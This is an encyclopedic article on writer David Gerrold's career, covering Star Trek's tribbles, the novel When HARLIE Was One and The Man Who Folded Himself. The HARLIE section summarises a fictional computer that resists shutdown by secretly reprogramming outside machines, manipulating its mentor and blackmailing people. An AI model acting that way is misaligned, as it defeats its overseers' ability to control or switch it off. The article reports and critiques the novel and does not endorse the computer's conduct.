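# David Gerrold: a career from "The Trouble with Tribbles" to When HARLIE Was One and The Martian Child

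## "The Trouble with Tribbles" and Gerrold's work on Star Trek

David Gerrold is an American screenwriter and science fiction novelist. He was born Jerrold David Friedman in Chicago in 1944 and grew up in Southern California. At 23 he sold a script to the television series *Star Trek*, and he has since published more than fifty books. He studied art and journalism for two years at a Los Angeles junior college, then cinema at the University of Southern California, where Irwin R. Blacker taught him to analyze scripts. In 1966 he was finishing a degree in theatre arts at San Fernando Valley State College.

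The Hugo and Nebula Awards are annual science fiction awards. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the Hugos, and members of the professional association of American science fiction writers vote on the Nebulas. Both awards have a category for the novelette, a story of 7,500 to 17,500 words, longer than a short story and shorter than a novella. Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) is a fix-up, a novel that an author assembles from stories first published separately.

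### Selling the story

*Star Trek*, Gene Roddenberry's series about Captain James Kirk and the starship *Enterprise*, began on NBC on Thursday, 8 September 1966. Gerrold had found an agent by telephoning his way down a Writers Guild list from the letter A. The agent had told him to watch the new autumn shows and submit something fast, in case a producer wanted to replace a bad episode. Gerrold later called this dumb advice, though profitable. He watched the first episode of *Star Trek* and had typed sixty pages by Monday afternoon.

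In the 1960s, a television writer could sell a story as a premise (a short idea), an outline (the full plot in prose) or a script with finished dialogue. Gerrold's sixty pages were an outline for a two-part story, "Tomorrow Was Yesterday". He retells the plot in *The Trouble With Tribbles* (1973), his book on the making of the episode. The *Enterprise* finds a colony ship that left Earth hundreds of years before and is now drifting toward a star. A forgotten mutiny has divided the people inside. An elite guards the control room, a nomadic underclass lives in the dark outer levels, and neither group knows that it is on a ship. Kirk reaches the controls by turning the lights up so high that only people wearing filtered lenses can see.

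Gene L. Coon, the producer who ran the series day to day, turned down the outline in a letter of 3 October 1966. He called it "by no means inadequate" but found Gerrold's ideas of what television could do "somewhat grandiose". He estimated that filming it would cost $600,000 to $700,000. The limit for a single episode in the following season was $185,000, so even the budget for two episodes would have covered little more than half the cost. Coon was still impressed enough to offer a meeting, where Gerrold mentioned an idea about small furry creatures that breed until they take over the *Enterprise*. Coon thought it cute but too expensive, since someone would have to build the creatures, and told him to send other stories if NBC renewed the series.

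In February 1967 Gerrold gave his agent five premises for *Star Trek*. In one, Kirk plays chess for the ship's freedom with his own crew as the pieces. Another, about a machine that destroys spaceships, was close to "The Doomsday Machine", which Norman Spinrad was already writing for the series. "The Protracted Man" was inspired by test footage for *West Side Story* in which the three colour negatives ran out of step, so that dancers separated into red, yellow and blue images when they moved. Gerrold invented a pilot whom an accident stretches in a similar way along the dimension of time. "Bandi" was about a three-foot teddy bear that broadcasts its emotions to the crew and turns them against Kirk. Gerrold expected either "The Protracted Man" or "Bandi" to sell.

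The fifth was "The Fuzzies", the idea that Coon had already refused. Gerrold modeled it on the rabbits in Australia, where a few animals released in 1859 multiplied enormously because they lacked predators. A trader sells balls of purring fluff to the shopkeepers of a trading post where Kirk is guarding a shipment of seed grain. While everyone watches for saboteurs, the fuzzies get into the warehouse and eat the grain. Spock, the ship's science officer, puts their number at 1,771,561. If each animal has a litter of ten every twelve hours, the population multiplies by eleven each time, so after three days one fuzzy has become eleven to the sixth power, which is exactly Spock's figure. The fuzzies then die from a virus that someone has put in the grain, which saves the planet that was going to plant it.

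Gerrold wanted the joke to show that dangerous aliens need not be ugly, and that cute ones might be the most dangerous because people would not recognise the threat. He also knew the premise was weak, and described it as a gag with no story. His agent had made it worse by having him move the action from a space station to a frontier town that the studio could shoot on an existing set. Gerrold had chosen the station partly because he could not bring himself to wreck a planet's ecology, even in fiction.

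### From fuzzies to tribbles

Coon's office replied in June. Gerrold assumed that the producers were short of scripts, but he later learned that they had already bought too many. The story editor, D. C. Fontana, had written to Coon that "The Fuzzies" was better than some of the stories in development. The plan was to buy the idea and give it to an experienced writer. Gerrold, who knew nothing of this, quit his job as a script typist at CBS after four days and went to see Coon.

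Coon marked up Gerrold's premise in pencil. He struck out the villain, a grain corporation protecting its monopoly, because American television did not make villains of big business, and suggested a quarrel between two planets instead. He also pointed out that security guards, not the captain, would watch a warehouse, and wrote "How?" next to the line in which the trader exposes the saboteur.

Gerrold used Blacker's method of putting scenes on index cards so that he could lay out each generation of fuzzies and fit the rest of the plot around them. The new outline, "A Fuzzy Thing Happened to Me...", brought in the Klingons, the *Enterprise*'s regular enemies, and moved the story back to a space station. Coon bought the outline. He did not commission a script, but he promised not to give the story to another writer for a month, and Gerrold delivered a first draft in two and a half days.

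The pencilled "How?" still had no good answer. Coon and the associate producer, Robert Justman, saw that the draft gave the crew no way to discover that Arne Darvin, an official's assistant, was a Klingon agent. Gerrold had the trader find out, but Coon thought this lacked punch. The solution was to have the fuzzies react badly to Klingons and so expose Darvin. Both men considered this hokey, but Coon told Gerrold to use it. The rewrite took another week. Gerrold came to think that Coon had contributed enough to deserve a co-writing credit, which is consistent with the notes. The premise had supplied the animals, the grain and the punch line, but much of the plot connecting them came from Coon's objections.

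Then the legal department worried about H. Beam Piper's novel *Little Fuzzy* (1962), so the creatures needed a new name. Gerrold said in *Trek Writer David Gerrold Looks Back* (2011), an interview on the official Star Trek website, that he wrote a list of silly words and crossed off the ones that were too silly, which left "tribble." His typewriter also caused a problem. It typed twelve characters to the inch instead of the industry's usual ten, so his sixty pages became eighty when the studio's typists copied them. Gerrold had to cut twenty pages. He removed a chase after the trader's ship and thought the story was better without it.

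Filming began in the second week of August 1967. Jacqueline Cumeré had sewn five hundred tribbles from synthetic fur, for $350. The crew needed all of them for the scene in which Kirk opens an overhead grain compartment and tribbles bury him to the chest, which they shot eight times. Gerrold had expected William Shatner, who played Kirk, to refuse to do the scene. NBC broadcast "The Trouble with Tribbles" on 29 December 1967.

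At the 1968 Hugo Awards, every nominee for best dramatic presentation was a *Star Trek* episode. "The Trouble with Tribbles" came second to "The City on the Edge of Forever", a tragic time-travel story by Harlan Ellison. Gerrold says that he and Ellison later agreed that Ellison's episode was the best and Gerrold's the most popular.

### Heinlein's flat cats

During the writing, a research firm that checked scripts for the studio noticed that tribbles resembled the flat cats in Robert A. Heinlein's novel *The Rolling Stones* (1952), Martian pets that also purr and multiply out of control. The firm advised buying the rights to the book. Gerrold had read it some fifteen years earlier and was afraid that he had plagiarised it without knowing. Coon telephoned Heinlein, who by Gerrold's account asked only for a signed copy of the script and sent a note of thanks after the broadcast. In a letter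 to Gerrold, Heinlein remarked that they both owed something to Ellis Parker Butler "and possibly to Noah". Butler's comic story "Pigs Is Pigs" is about guinea pigs that will not stop breeding.

Heinlein's own recollection, in his authorized biography, is much sourer. Coon had given him a "sob story". Heinlein had just been through an expensive plagiarism suit against the film-maker Roger Corman and did not want another, so he agreed to waive any claim. He had misgivings when he saw the script but let it go. He could have written off a single episode to experience, but the tribbles kept returning, and he came to regret that. He said that if Jesus Christ telephoned him on business now, he would refer him to his agent.

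The two versions agree that Coon asked and that Heinlein gave up his claim. They disagree about how gladly he did so, and he may well have been gracious to a young writer in 1967 and resentful once the creatures had become a commercial property. Gerrold discussed the matter again in a 1994 letter to David Alexander, Roddenberry's authorized biographer, which the fan blog Trekdom published with Gerrold's consent in *David Gerrold on Roddenberry, the "authorized" biography, and Star Trek* (2007). He wrote that he had been a friend of Heinlein and his wife Virginia from 1971, and that she had later entrusted him with Heinlein's cat. That is good evidence that she thought well of him, but it has little bearing on what Heinlein thought of the waiver. Gerrold puts Heinlein first when he lists the authors he read as a child in the Van Nuys public library, so it is easy to believe that he borrowed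 from an unconscious memory. The flat cats' story has nothing like the poisoned grain or the disguised Klingon.

### Other scripts and the two books of 1973

Coon had bought the tribble script cheaply, and he used the $1,500 left over to pay Gerrold to rewrite "I, Mudd". In that episode androids capture the crew, and the producers had spent two weeks trying to get everyone down to the androids' planet by the first commercial. Gerrold proposed that an android walk in and announce that the job was done. He also added five hundred identical android women. Coon offered to seek a screen credit for him, which would have brought him more money when the episode was repeated, but Gerrold refused because that money would have come out of Stephen Kandel's share.

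His other credit on the original series was for the story of "The Cloud Minders", but the finished episode disappointed him. It is about a society whose comforts depend on the labour of an underclass. Gerrold wanted Spock to say at the end that reform would take years, and the ship's doctor to wonder how many children would die in the meantime. Fred Freiberger, who produced the third season, and the writer Margaret Armen replaced this with a plot in which a gas impairs the workers' minds and masks are supplied to protect them.

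In 1973 Gerrold published two books about the series. *The Trouble With Tribbles* contains the script, his failed story premises and his account of the sale. According to Memory Alpha's *The Trouble with Tribbles*, an entry in a fan-written encyclopedia, it was the first book on the production of a single television episode. *The World of Star Trek* is a critical study of the whole series, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Gerrold, David* calls its analysis perceptive. In it, Gerrold complained that Kirk kept leading landing parties himself. He made the same point in the tribble book by comparing Kirk to the captain of an aircraft carrier, who does not fly the planes. Some teachers adopted both books as textbooks.

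Gerrold later wrote "Bem" and "More Tribbles, More Troubles" for the animated *Star Trek* of 1973–74. The second was a sequel that he had first proposed for the original show's third season. The Carsey-Wolf Center's *A Conversation With David Gerrold* (2016) lists among his credits five episodes of the children's series *Land of the Lost*, for which he invented the reptilian Sleestak, and scripts for *Logan's Run*, *The Twilight Zone* and *Babylon 5*. In the letter to Alexander, he wrote that he had also created *Land of the Lost* for its producers, Sid and Marty Krofft.

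"Tomorrow Was Yesterday" did not sell, but Gerrold drew several novels from it. At his agent's suggestion, he changed the names and offered it as a film, without success, then tried it as a novel. After eighty pages the story had moved away from his original idea, and he decided to continue in the new direction. Dell published the result in 1972 as *Yesterday's Children*, about a conflict between a starship's captain and first officer. Gerrold used the original idea of the lost colony ship in a *Star Trek* novel, *The Galactic Whirlpool* (1980). The first officer of *Yesterday's Children* returned in the Star Wolf novels, which began in 1990. HARLIE, the computer from *When HARLIE Was One*, also appears in the series, as a ship's "intelligence engine". The space battles in these novels resemble submarine hunts, with ships too far apart to see each other.

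### *The Next Generation* and "Blood and Fire"

When Paramount announced a new series, *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, in the autumn of 1986, Roddenberry brought Gerrold onto the staff. The series premiered in 1987 with an older, more thoughtful captain who stayed aboard while his first officer led the missions. Gerrold had argued for this arrangement in *The World of Star Trek*, and he regards it as probably his best contribution. Trekdom also traces the Klingon on the bridge, the ship's counselor and the families on board to his ideas from the 1970s, and even suggests that he deserved the title of co-creator.

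Gerrold himself claimed less, telling Alexander that he had written the first version of the guide for the show's writers and directors and had created and named the character Geordi La Forge. After he left, the Writers Guild brought an arbitration against Paramount on his behalf for unpaid wages. His agent added a claim for co-creator credit, which Gerrold said he hadn't been told about. The Guild rejected that claim because the show was a spin-off of Roddenberry's original. Paramount settled the rest on confidential terms.

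Gerrold's best-remembered quarrel at Star Trek was over a script. In November 1986 he was taking notes at a convention in Boston when Franklin Hummel, the director of a gay science fiction group, asked Roddenberry whether the new crew would include a gay character. Hummel thought this was the next step after the old show's Black and Asian bridge officers. Gerrold told Salon for *Gay "Trek"* (2001) that Roddenberry agreed and repeated this to his staff in Los Angeles, where one colleague made a joke of it. Soon afterwards Rick Berman, then a studio executive, sent over a memo of about fifty story ideas, the third of which was AIDS. Gerrold took this to mean that Roddenberry and the studio were both open to these subjects.

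His script, "Blood and Fire", sends the *Enterprise* to help a medical research ship whose crew is infested with "Regulan blood worms". The infection is so deadly that standing orders require the destruction of any ship that carries it. Treatment requires a complete transfusion, and the frightened crew of the *Enterprise* has to donate the blood. Gerrold was writing about the fear of AIDS more than the disease. People had become scared even to donate blood, and he hoped to end the episode with a card asking viewers to give blood. Two men on the rescue team are a couple. As Gerrold describes it, the script conveys this in one exchange, when the first officer asks how long they have been together and one answers, "Since the academy."

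Roddenberry sent a telegram saying that everybody loved the script, but then critical memos began to arrive. One warned that some stations would show the series at four in the afternoon and that mothers would write in. *Gerrold Discusses Lost 'TNG' Episode* (Kristine, 2003) quotes D. C. Fontana, who also worked on the new show, from her introduction to the novel Gerrold based on the story. She wrote that Roddenberry showed the script to his lawyer and came back with a new opinion, that the worms were "aesthetically displeasing" and the couple would have to go or become heterosexual. The producers eventually shelved the script.

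Richard Arnold, Roddenberry's research consultant, gave Salon a different explanation, which was that the script was poor. He had read all of Gerrold's early books and thought it well below them. He remembered the couple as stereotypes, with one partner fretting like a wife whenever the other went into danger, and found this absurd in Starfleet officers. Ernie Over, Roddenberry's personal assistant, said that Gerrold had an agenda and had made a career of such complaints. Arnold's domestic scene is hard to reconcile with Gerrold's single exchange, and Arnold and Gerrold may have had different drafts in mind.

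When a television script is poor, the usual remedy is to rewrite it, as Coon had made Gerrold do in 1967, but the instruction that Fontana reports was not about the quality of the writing. Fontana was not a neutral source, since she was Gerrold's friend and was introducing his book. But Arnold himself gave evidence that supports her account. He told Salon that during the filming of a 1990 episode, "The Offspring", the cast and crew wanted a same-sex couple holding hands in the background, and a producer came to the set to prevent it. He and Over both accepted that Roddenberry's subordinates had deliberately kept gay characters out. Even a better script for "Blood and Fire" would probably have met the same resistance if it had kept the same two men.

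Gerrold blames the lawyer, Leonard Maizlish, more than Roddenberry, whose health and memory were failing. He says that Maizlish rewrote scripts in breach of Guild rules, turned Roddenberry against his old friends, and once insulted Gerrold to his face with an anti-gay slur. Maizlish had died by the time Salon printed this. Others support at least part of his account. Alexander, whose biography Gerrold had attacked for its portrait of him, called Maizlish "Roddenberry's dark presence". In a 2013 tweet reproduced by Uproxx, Berman wrote that Maizlish used to give him notes, presented as Roddenberry's, that Berman was pretty sure were Maizlish's own.

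Gerrold had other reasons for leaving besides the shelved script, which may not have been the main one. He never mentions it in the 1994 letter, the earliest of these accounts. He writes that the lawyer had turned the production into "an armed camp", that the stress had made him ill and that he quit in June, evidently June 1987, before the series aired. In the second part of *Trek Writer David Gerrold Looks Back*, he gives both reasons and says that he asked Roddenberry not to renew his contract. He did not regret leaving. "Blood and Fire" became the third Star Wolf novel in 2004, and he later directed a version of it, with Kirk's crew, for the fan-made series *Star Trek: New Voyages*.

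## When HARLIE Was One, the novel about a computer that resists being switched off

In December 1969, two years after "The Trouble with Tribbles" aired, Gerrold published the first of four magazine stories about HARLIE, a self-aware computer whose owners want to switch him off. Gerrold turned the stories into the novel *When HARLIE Was One*, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes as perhaps his best-known work.

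### From *Galaxy* to the novel

All four stories appeared in the magazine *Galaxy*. The online catalogue Telltale Books lists "Oracle for a White Rabbit" as the first, followed by "The God Machine" in May 1970. "The Trouble with G.O.D." (May–June 1972) and "For G.O.D.'s Sake" (July–August 1972) followed two years later. Nelson Doubleday published the novel for the Science Fiction Book Club in July 1972, and Ballantine's paperback came out in October. Because the last story and the novel appeared at almost the same time, Gerrold may have taken the two later stories from a book he had already written.

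The novel was a finalist for the Nebula Award for best novel of 1972 and for the Hugo in 1973. Gerrold had already published *The Flying Sorcerers* (1971) with Larry Niven, though BenBella Books, which reissued *When HARLIE Was One* in 2014, calls the later book a debut.

### How HARLIE stays switched on

A company named Human Analogue Computers built and owns HARLIE, the first self-aware, self-programming computer. In the 1972 text, his name stands for Human Analogue Robot, Life Input Equivalents. David Auberson, a research psychologist, is his mentor, and Don Handley is the engineer who designed him. According to *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* (Novotny, 2019), their first problem is that HARLIE sometimes "trips out" and produces wild, strange poetry. Auberson works out that HARLIE is trying to understand human beings, who seem irrational to him. HARLIE then asks what human existence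 is for, and Auberson has no answer.

Meanwhile the project has become very expensive. Carl Elzer, the newest member of the board, suggests shutting HARLIE down and selling the parts to recover some of the stockholders' money. Auberson has to show that HARLIE can make a profit, but Elzer and the chairman, Dorne, have already made up their minds.

Auberson finds out that HARLIE is connecting to computers outside the company and reprogramming them. HARLIE has also been writing secretly to Stanley Kroft, the scientist whose "hyper-state" process made HARLIE's self-awareness possible. And he is matching Auberson with Annie Stimson, Dorne's executive secretary, so openly that he seems to want Auberson to notice what he can do. Auberson and Handley start to worry that they have lost control of him.

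HARLIE then answers the demand for a profit by proposing a G.O.D. machine, or Graphic Omniscient Device. It would give him access to all knowledge, so that he could solve every human problem and become a kind of god. He has the company's printers turn out 180,000 feet (about 34 miles) of specifications, including detailed instructions for carrying out the project. The specifications cause an uproar at the company and its branches around the country.

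HARLIE also resorts to blackmail, which angers Auberson. Greg Gauthier, in *Book Review: When Harlie Was One*, thinks this anger is important because Auberson has come to see himself as something like HARLIE's father and senses that the love between them is fading.

Auberson goes into the decisive board meeting certain that HARLIE is doomed. He argues for the G.O.D. machine with such fervour that Annie turns white. By Gauthier's account, he promises absolute certainty about everything, down to what a person should eat for breakfast. But his argument does not decide the matter. Kroft, whom HARLIE had been writing to in secret, turns out to be a major shareholder, and he saves HARLIE by bullying the board into accepting the plan.

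Afterwards Auberson learns that the G.O.D. machine will be useful mainly to HARLIE and is not the salvation for humanity he had imagined. HARLIE has been manipulating events all along. Auberson takes the news quite calmly and reflects that people may need to find a "new game" to play.

### Is HARLIE a person, and was Auberson used?

Auberson has no doubt that HARLIE is a person. He believes that anything with a rational consciousness is a human being, whether its body is carbon or silicon. Gauthier complains that hardly anyone in the book challenges this view or explains what "sentient" means. Elzer does ask whether HARLIE is sane, but Gerrold makes him such a petty villain that the reader may not take the question seriously. The novel therefore presents Auberson's opinion at length without really testing it.

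HARLIE's behaviour does not settle whether he is a person either. According to the Worlds Without End synopsis of *When Harlie Was One*, he worries about his sexual identity and admits to having ethics but no morals. He schemes to save his life, but people also scheme, often with less at stake, so his scheming does not prove that he isn't a person.

It is harder to decide whether HARLIE helped Auberson or used him. Worlds Without End credits HARLIE with making Auberson more of a human being and helping him learn how to love. But Annie works for the chairman who wants HARLIE dismantled, and Auberson has to defend HARLIE to the board. A romance that made Auberson happy and grateful could have served HARLIE well. He may have both helped Auberson and used him. After the board has approved the plan, HARLIE realises that his new powers will cut him off from Auberson and Handley, and he dislikes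 the idea. This is probably the best evidence that his affection is real, because by then he has won and has little reason to pretend.

### The VIRUS program

The novel is also known among computer security specialists because its characters discuss a program called VIRUS. Steve Bellovin copied out the passage from the original version of the book in *Re: Viruses DO belong here!* (1992), a message to an online security forum.

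In Gerrold's description, a computer with VIRUS dials telephone numbers at random until it reaches another computer. The program then copies itself to the second machine and erases itself from the first. Its author also wrote and sold a cure, VACCINE. Then a fault, perhaps on a telephone line, garbled a transmission, and the new copy lacked the order to erase itself. After that, machines stayed infected when they passed VIRUS on, and both they and the machines they had called went on dialling. Eventually every computer with a telephone link would have the program. One speaker adds that someone could use VIRUS to steal or falsify information on other computers with no risk of detection. HARLIE does something similar when he reprograms machines outside the company.

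Interest in the passage grew after 2 November 1988, when a self-copying program spread to thousands of computers on the Internet. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, described the event in a technical report, *The Internet Worm Incident*. He credited Gerrold with the first published use, as far as he knew, of "virus" to describe something that infects a computer, and traced it to the short stories about the G.O.D. machine.

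Gregory Benford has a strong rival claim. His story "The Scarred Man", which he later put online as *The Scarred Man Returns*, appeared in *Venture* magazine in May 1970. Sapiro, a minor executive at a computer combine, and his brother-in-law Garner write a program that makes a computer dial seven-digit numbers at random, about one every twenty minutes. When another computer of the same type answers, the program copies itself across. It takes a few seconds at a time from other people's jobs, so the machines seem to be slowing down. Garner calculates that it will reach half of the combine's computers in North America in five months. The two men then become consultants and charge enormous fees to remove it. Sapiro calls the program VIRUS and the cure VACCINE.

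3OHA's *Malware in 1970s science fiction* (2022), a post on Juan Tapiador's blog, recounts that Benford had tried the idea out by writing such a program in Fortran in about 1969, while working at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California. The science fiction news site File 770 has promised to uphold his claim to the computer virus "against all rivals", but Benford contributes regularly to the site.

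In a preface to the 2014 edition, which 3OHA quotes, Gerrold says he first heard of VIRUS and VACCINE in the late summer of 1968, from a programmer who told him about them as a joke. He found the idea funny and used it in the next HARLIE story, where he also suggested that such a program could steal data.

Gerrold and Benford are unlikely to have come up with the same pair of names and the same random dialling independently. Both may have picked up a joke circulating among programmers. But Gerrold probably knew Benford's story too, because one of his characters remarks that a science fiction writer once wrote a story about VIRUS and that "the thing had been around a long time before that". Gerrold seems to be acknowledging Benford while claiming that the idea was older than both their stories.

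The dates also cast doubt on Spafford's version. Only "Oracle for a White Rabbit" came out before Benford's story, and "The God Machine" appeared in the same month. Bellovin did not know whether the passage had been in any of the magazine stories. Unless it was in the first one, Benford was at least as early. Gerrold's program does have features that Benford's lacks. Benford's characters steal computer time, while Gerrold saw that the information on the machines was also worth stealing, and he imagined a copying error that made the program more dangerous.

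Even the 1972 date is in some doubt. In *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*, May (1994) recalled interviews in which Gerrold said the virus section had been cut from the first edition. May also remembered that Gerrold and his publisher had put some of it back in later printings, after John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) made people curious about computer "worms". Bellovin's copy does not disprove May's account, because a later printing would still carry the 1972 copyright date. But May had no citations and warned that his memory might be faulty.

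In a discussion that includes McCandlish's *Antedating "virus" of the computer type* (2019), Bill Mullins said that the *Oxford English Dictionary* dated the computing sense of "virus" to 1972 and cited Gerrold's novel as its source. Mullins thought the dictionary should at least mention Benford, even though VIRUS is only the name of one program in Benford's story. Gerrold's use is slightly closer to the modern one because his character speaks of "a VIRUS program".

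By later definitions, neither writer had described a virus. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, repeated the credit to Gerrold but pointed out that a virus, in the accepted sense, alters other programs to include a copy of itself. Gerrold's VIRUS is closer to a worm, a program that runs on its own and travels between machines, though Bellovin saw no essential difference between the two. There is also no sign that the technical term came from the novel. Fred Cohen, who formally defined "computer virus" in 1983, said that his adviser, Leonard Adleman, had suggested the name.

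### Release 2.0

Bantam published a revised edition in 1988 as *When H.A.R.L.I.E. Was One (Release 2.0)*. The 2014 reissue uses this text, and Gauthier mistakenly dates the revision to 2014. Gerrold changed what HARLIE's name stands for to Human Analog Replication, Lethetic Intelligence Engine. He also rewrote much of the dialogue and updated the technology, but kept the plot. He evidently preferred the new version, since he advises readers in his preface to the reissue to avoid the original.

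VIRUS survived the revision and became more capable. The longer passages that 3OHA quotes are evidently from the new text, as they use the word "worm", which Brunner's novel had made familiar. A programmer can now give VIRUS a directory of telephone numbers instead of letting it dial at random, and can set it to infect only one company's machines, look for particular information and report back. The book calls these more precise programs WORMS, and a character warns Auberson about the damage they could do to "vital installations".

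The same passages describe defences arranged in levels. At level three, the computer discards incoming data that fails a checksum, a calculation that shows whether data has changed in transit. At level six, it tests files for hostile programs, which the book calls spores, phages and parasites. At level eleven, it runs new software in a simulation before accepting it. The characters do not expect these defences to be enough, and one says that for every VACCINE somebody could write a VIRUS immune to it. Auberson also mentions the alternative of leaving the data banks without a telephone link, but that would be too inefficient.

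### What readers made of it

The science fiction writer Theodore Sturgeon reviewed the novel in *Galaxy* in January 1973 and found in it "a good freight of social and psychological insight". *Galaxy* had published the HARLIE stories, so the novel was likely to get a sympathetic review there.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is much less favorable, saying that the book's treatment of life's big questions has "an air of profundity not wholly justified by the content". It says Release 2.0 tells the story better but shows little improvement in its picture of artificial intelligence. Gerrold's advice to skip the 1972 version suggests he agreed that the later version tells the story better, but it doesn't address the complaint about depth, which applies to both versions.

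Two later readers of the revised text enjoyed the book but found similar faults. Terence Eden (2022), in *Book Review*, started it just as news broke that someone at Google believed an AI there was sentient. He called the book great and described a reasoning computer that can blackmail people as "the stuff of nightmares". But he found the story, told almost entirely in dialogue, a little tedious, and he wished Annie would do something besides swoon over Auberson. Gauthier had a similar complaint about her. When she turns white in the boardroom, he expected her to take Auberson aside and warn him about megalomania, but she never does.

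Gauthier's main objection is political. HARLIE promises to serve humanity, but he will decide what people need and how to provide it. The G.O.D. machine would calculate the greatest good for the greatest number, leaving individuals nothing to decide. Gauthier calls this an "artificial despot" and sees it as an original variation on Frankenstein, in which the creature smothers mankind with protection instead of destroying it. He is disappointed that Gerrold seems to present it as a triumph.

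Gauthier also doubts that HARLIE is as wise as he is meant to be. HARLIE has supposedly read almost everything, yet when he and Auberson discuss love, he offers only a few modern definitions that reduce it to a feeling. He never mentions Thomas Aquinas, for whom love meant willing the good of another person. Gauthier counted about 637 uses of "know" and related words in the novel but found no passage in which anyone asks what knowledge is. He concludes that HARLIE knows only what Gerrold knew. Any author who invents a superhuman mind has this problem, but Gerrold made it worse by writing so much of the book as conversation, in which HARLIE has to show his wisdom.

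The charge that Gerrold celebrates the despot is less convincing because of the ending. If he had wanted a simple triumph, he could have stopped when the board voted. Instead he reveals that the machine Auberson had praised so highly was mainly for HARLIE's benefit. Gauthier's objection to how easily Auberson accepts this is more convincing. A few pages earlier, the thought of losing HARLIE had plunged Auberson into depression, yet now he shrugs at a change that could matter to everyone on Earth. Nobody else in the book stays alarmed for long either, though the reader has good reason to be.

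### HARLIE's later appearances and Gerrold on real computers

Gerrold brought HARLIE back in several other books. In the Star Wolf novels, Earth's navy routinely installs HARLIE computers to run its warships. HARLIE also appears in the Dingilliad, a trilogy published between 2000 and 2002, and in *A Nest for Nightmares*, the unpublished fifth book of *The War Against the Chtorr*.

Gerrold has also written about real computers. In 1999 he predicted in the magazine *Smart Reseller* that the mobile phone, pocket organiser, camera, music player and several other gadgets he carried would merge "sometime in the next few years" into a box less than an inch thick and smaller than a pack of playing cards. It would have a colour screen and a connection for a keyboard and monitor, and it would understand speech, translate languages and handle email.

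Gerrold also expected the device to run errands. Its owner could ask for a Japanese restaurant near a certain hotel in Tulsa, and it would book a table and arrange transport, or try for an Italian restaurant if there was no Japanese one. He named it the Personal Information Telecommunications Agent, or Pita, and noted that this could also stand for "pain in the ass", because so much connectivity would destroy what was left of everyone's privacy. Smartphones had most of the hardware he described within about ten years, but software that could be trusted with the errands took longer.

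Gerrold discussed HARLIE again in *042*, an episode of the podcast AI and You released on 5 April 2021. The host focused on the novel and found it more thoughtful than most stories of its kind about how a conscious machine and the people around it change one another. Others report that Gerrold has since written a series of Facebook posts about how AI works and how he could use it as a tool.

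## The Man Who Folded Himself and the unfinished War Against the Chtorr

Random House published *The Man Who Folded Himself* in 1973, a year after *When HARLIE Was One*. It is a short time-travel novel, 148 pages in the first edition, in which nearly every character is the same man. In 1983 Gerrold began *The War Against the Chtorr*, an alien invasion series that has reached four volumes and remains unfinished.

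### The time belt and its rule

Daniel Eakins is a college student in 1975 when his Uncle Jim, who brought him up, offers him a bigger allowance if he will keep a diary. Then Jim dies, and instead of the $143 million Jim had talked about, Daniel inherits a manuscript and a belt that carries its wearer to any date he sets. According to couchtomoon's (2014) reader's review, *The Man Who Folded Himself*, the belt's instructions take up seven pages of the novel. The instructions also explain how to slow down, speed up or stop the world outside.

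In Gerrold's novel, changing the past starts another history, whereas in some time-travel fiction it rewrites the only one. Markus (2006), in *The man who folded himself*, compares this branching to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting. Daniel, the time traveler, could kill his own father without paradox, because the man would die in a different history from the one in which Daniel was born.

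It also means that Daniel can never really undo anything. Another reader's review, thrak's *The Man Who Folded Himself* (2013), quotes Daniel's line "I went back and talked myself out of eliminating Jesus Christ." By Gerrold's rule, the history without Jesus still exists. Daniel has left it for one in which a younger Daniel took his advice, and now there are two Daniels.

### Counting Daniels at the racetrack

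In one of his first experiments, Daniel jumps a day ahead and finds himself, a day older, waiting for him. The older Daniel calls himself Don. They take the next day's newspaper to the races, pose as twins and win a fortune. A day later, Daniel becomes Don and takes his younger self to the track.

If there were only one history, this would be a simple loop. One Daniel would go to the races twice, first as Dan and then as Don. Gerrold's rule produces more of him. *Time Travel Is Sometimes Very Annoying... IV* (2019), a post on the blog Logic of Time Travel, spells the rule out. Every jump, forward or back, takes the traveler into a new history for good. The new history copies the old one, including any earlier arrivals, and adds his latest arrival. If the races are on a Monday, the bet goes like this:

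1. Daniel leaves Monday in history 1 and never comes back to it.
2. He arrives on Tuesday in history 2. Nobody is waiting for him, because no Daniel has gone back yet. He buys a newspaper and returns to Monday, just after he left.
3. He is now in history 3. He bets alone, wins and lives on until Tuesday, when a second Daniel arrives from Monday, just as he did himself in history 2. The first Daniel introduces himself as Don, and they go back together.
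4. In history 4, Dan and Don reach the track on Monday. But this history also copies the arrival of the lone gambler from history 3, so there are three Daniels at the races. A fourth is due on Tuesday.

The post concludes that Gerrold broke his own rule, since nobody should have met Daniel on his first jump, and that Gerrold did not notice the spare copies. But Markus found the book logically consistent, as far as he could tell. The first objection is easier to answer than the problem of the lone gambler, because the Daniel who keeps the diary need not be the first one who ever jumped. If he is the second, he finds Don waiting, as Gerrold wrote it.

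A third Daniel turns up in the novel to warn the other two against winning so much. He can't cancel the winnings he regrets, only persuade Dan and Don to bet less in their own timeline, where he is now an additional Daniel.

### A cast of one

Daniel keeps company with the spare Daniels. His changes have wiped out every trace of his childhood, and couchtomoon observes that he doesn't want to meet anyone else. He spends much of his time at a house party in 1999 with dozens of Daniels of different ages. He and Don become lovers.

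Then the other selves stop appearing. Lonely, Daniel goes back many thousands of years, to a time his changes have not touched, and meets Diane, a female version of himself. She got her belt from an Aunt Jane and has had an affair with a Donna. Diane becomes pregnant. Daniel secretly uses future technology to ensure that the child is a son, and she does the same for a daughter, so their histories split and each of them leaves with a child. Daniel later wants to find her again, but a deranged version of himself has erased the point in time where they could meet.

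He raises the boy in the 1950s and eventually realizes that he has become Uncle Jim and that his son is the Daniel who will inherit the belt. The only other named character is the lawyer who telephones about Jim's death, and Daniel doesn't quite catch the name ("Biggs-or-Briggs-or-something"). The novel is the diary Jim asked for. At the end, a young Daniel has read it and must decide whether to put on the belt.

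Gerrold discussed the sex in *The Man Who Folded Himself* in *David Gerrold*, a Lightspeed interview with Mark Oshiro. He had been asking himself what he would do with a time belt, and the point of the book was to go as far as possible. He remembered thinking, "if I don't write the gay scene, I'll be copping out." Until then he had worried about what his mother would say if she read his work, but afterwards he stopped worrying about how much of himself was in a story. He returned to the subject of sex in *Moonstar Odyssey* (1977), about a world where people are born hermaphrodites and settle into one sex at adolescence, if at all.

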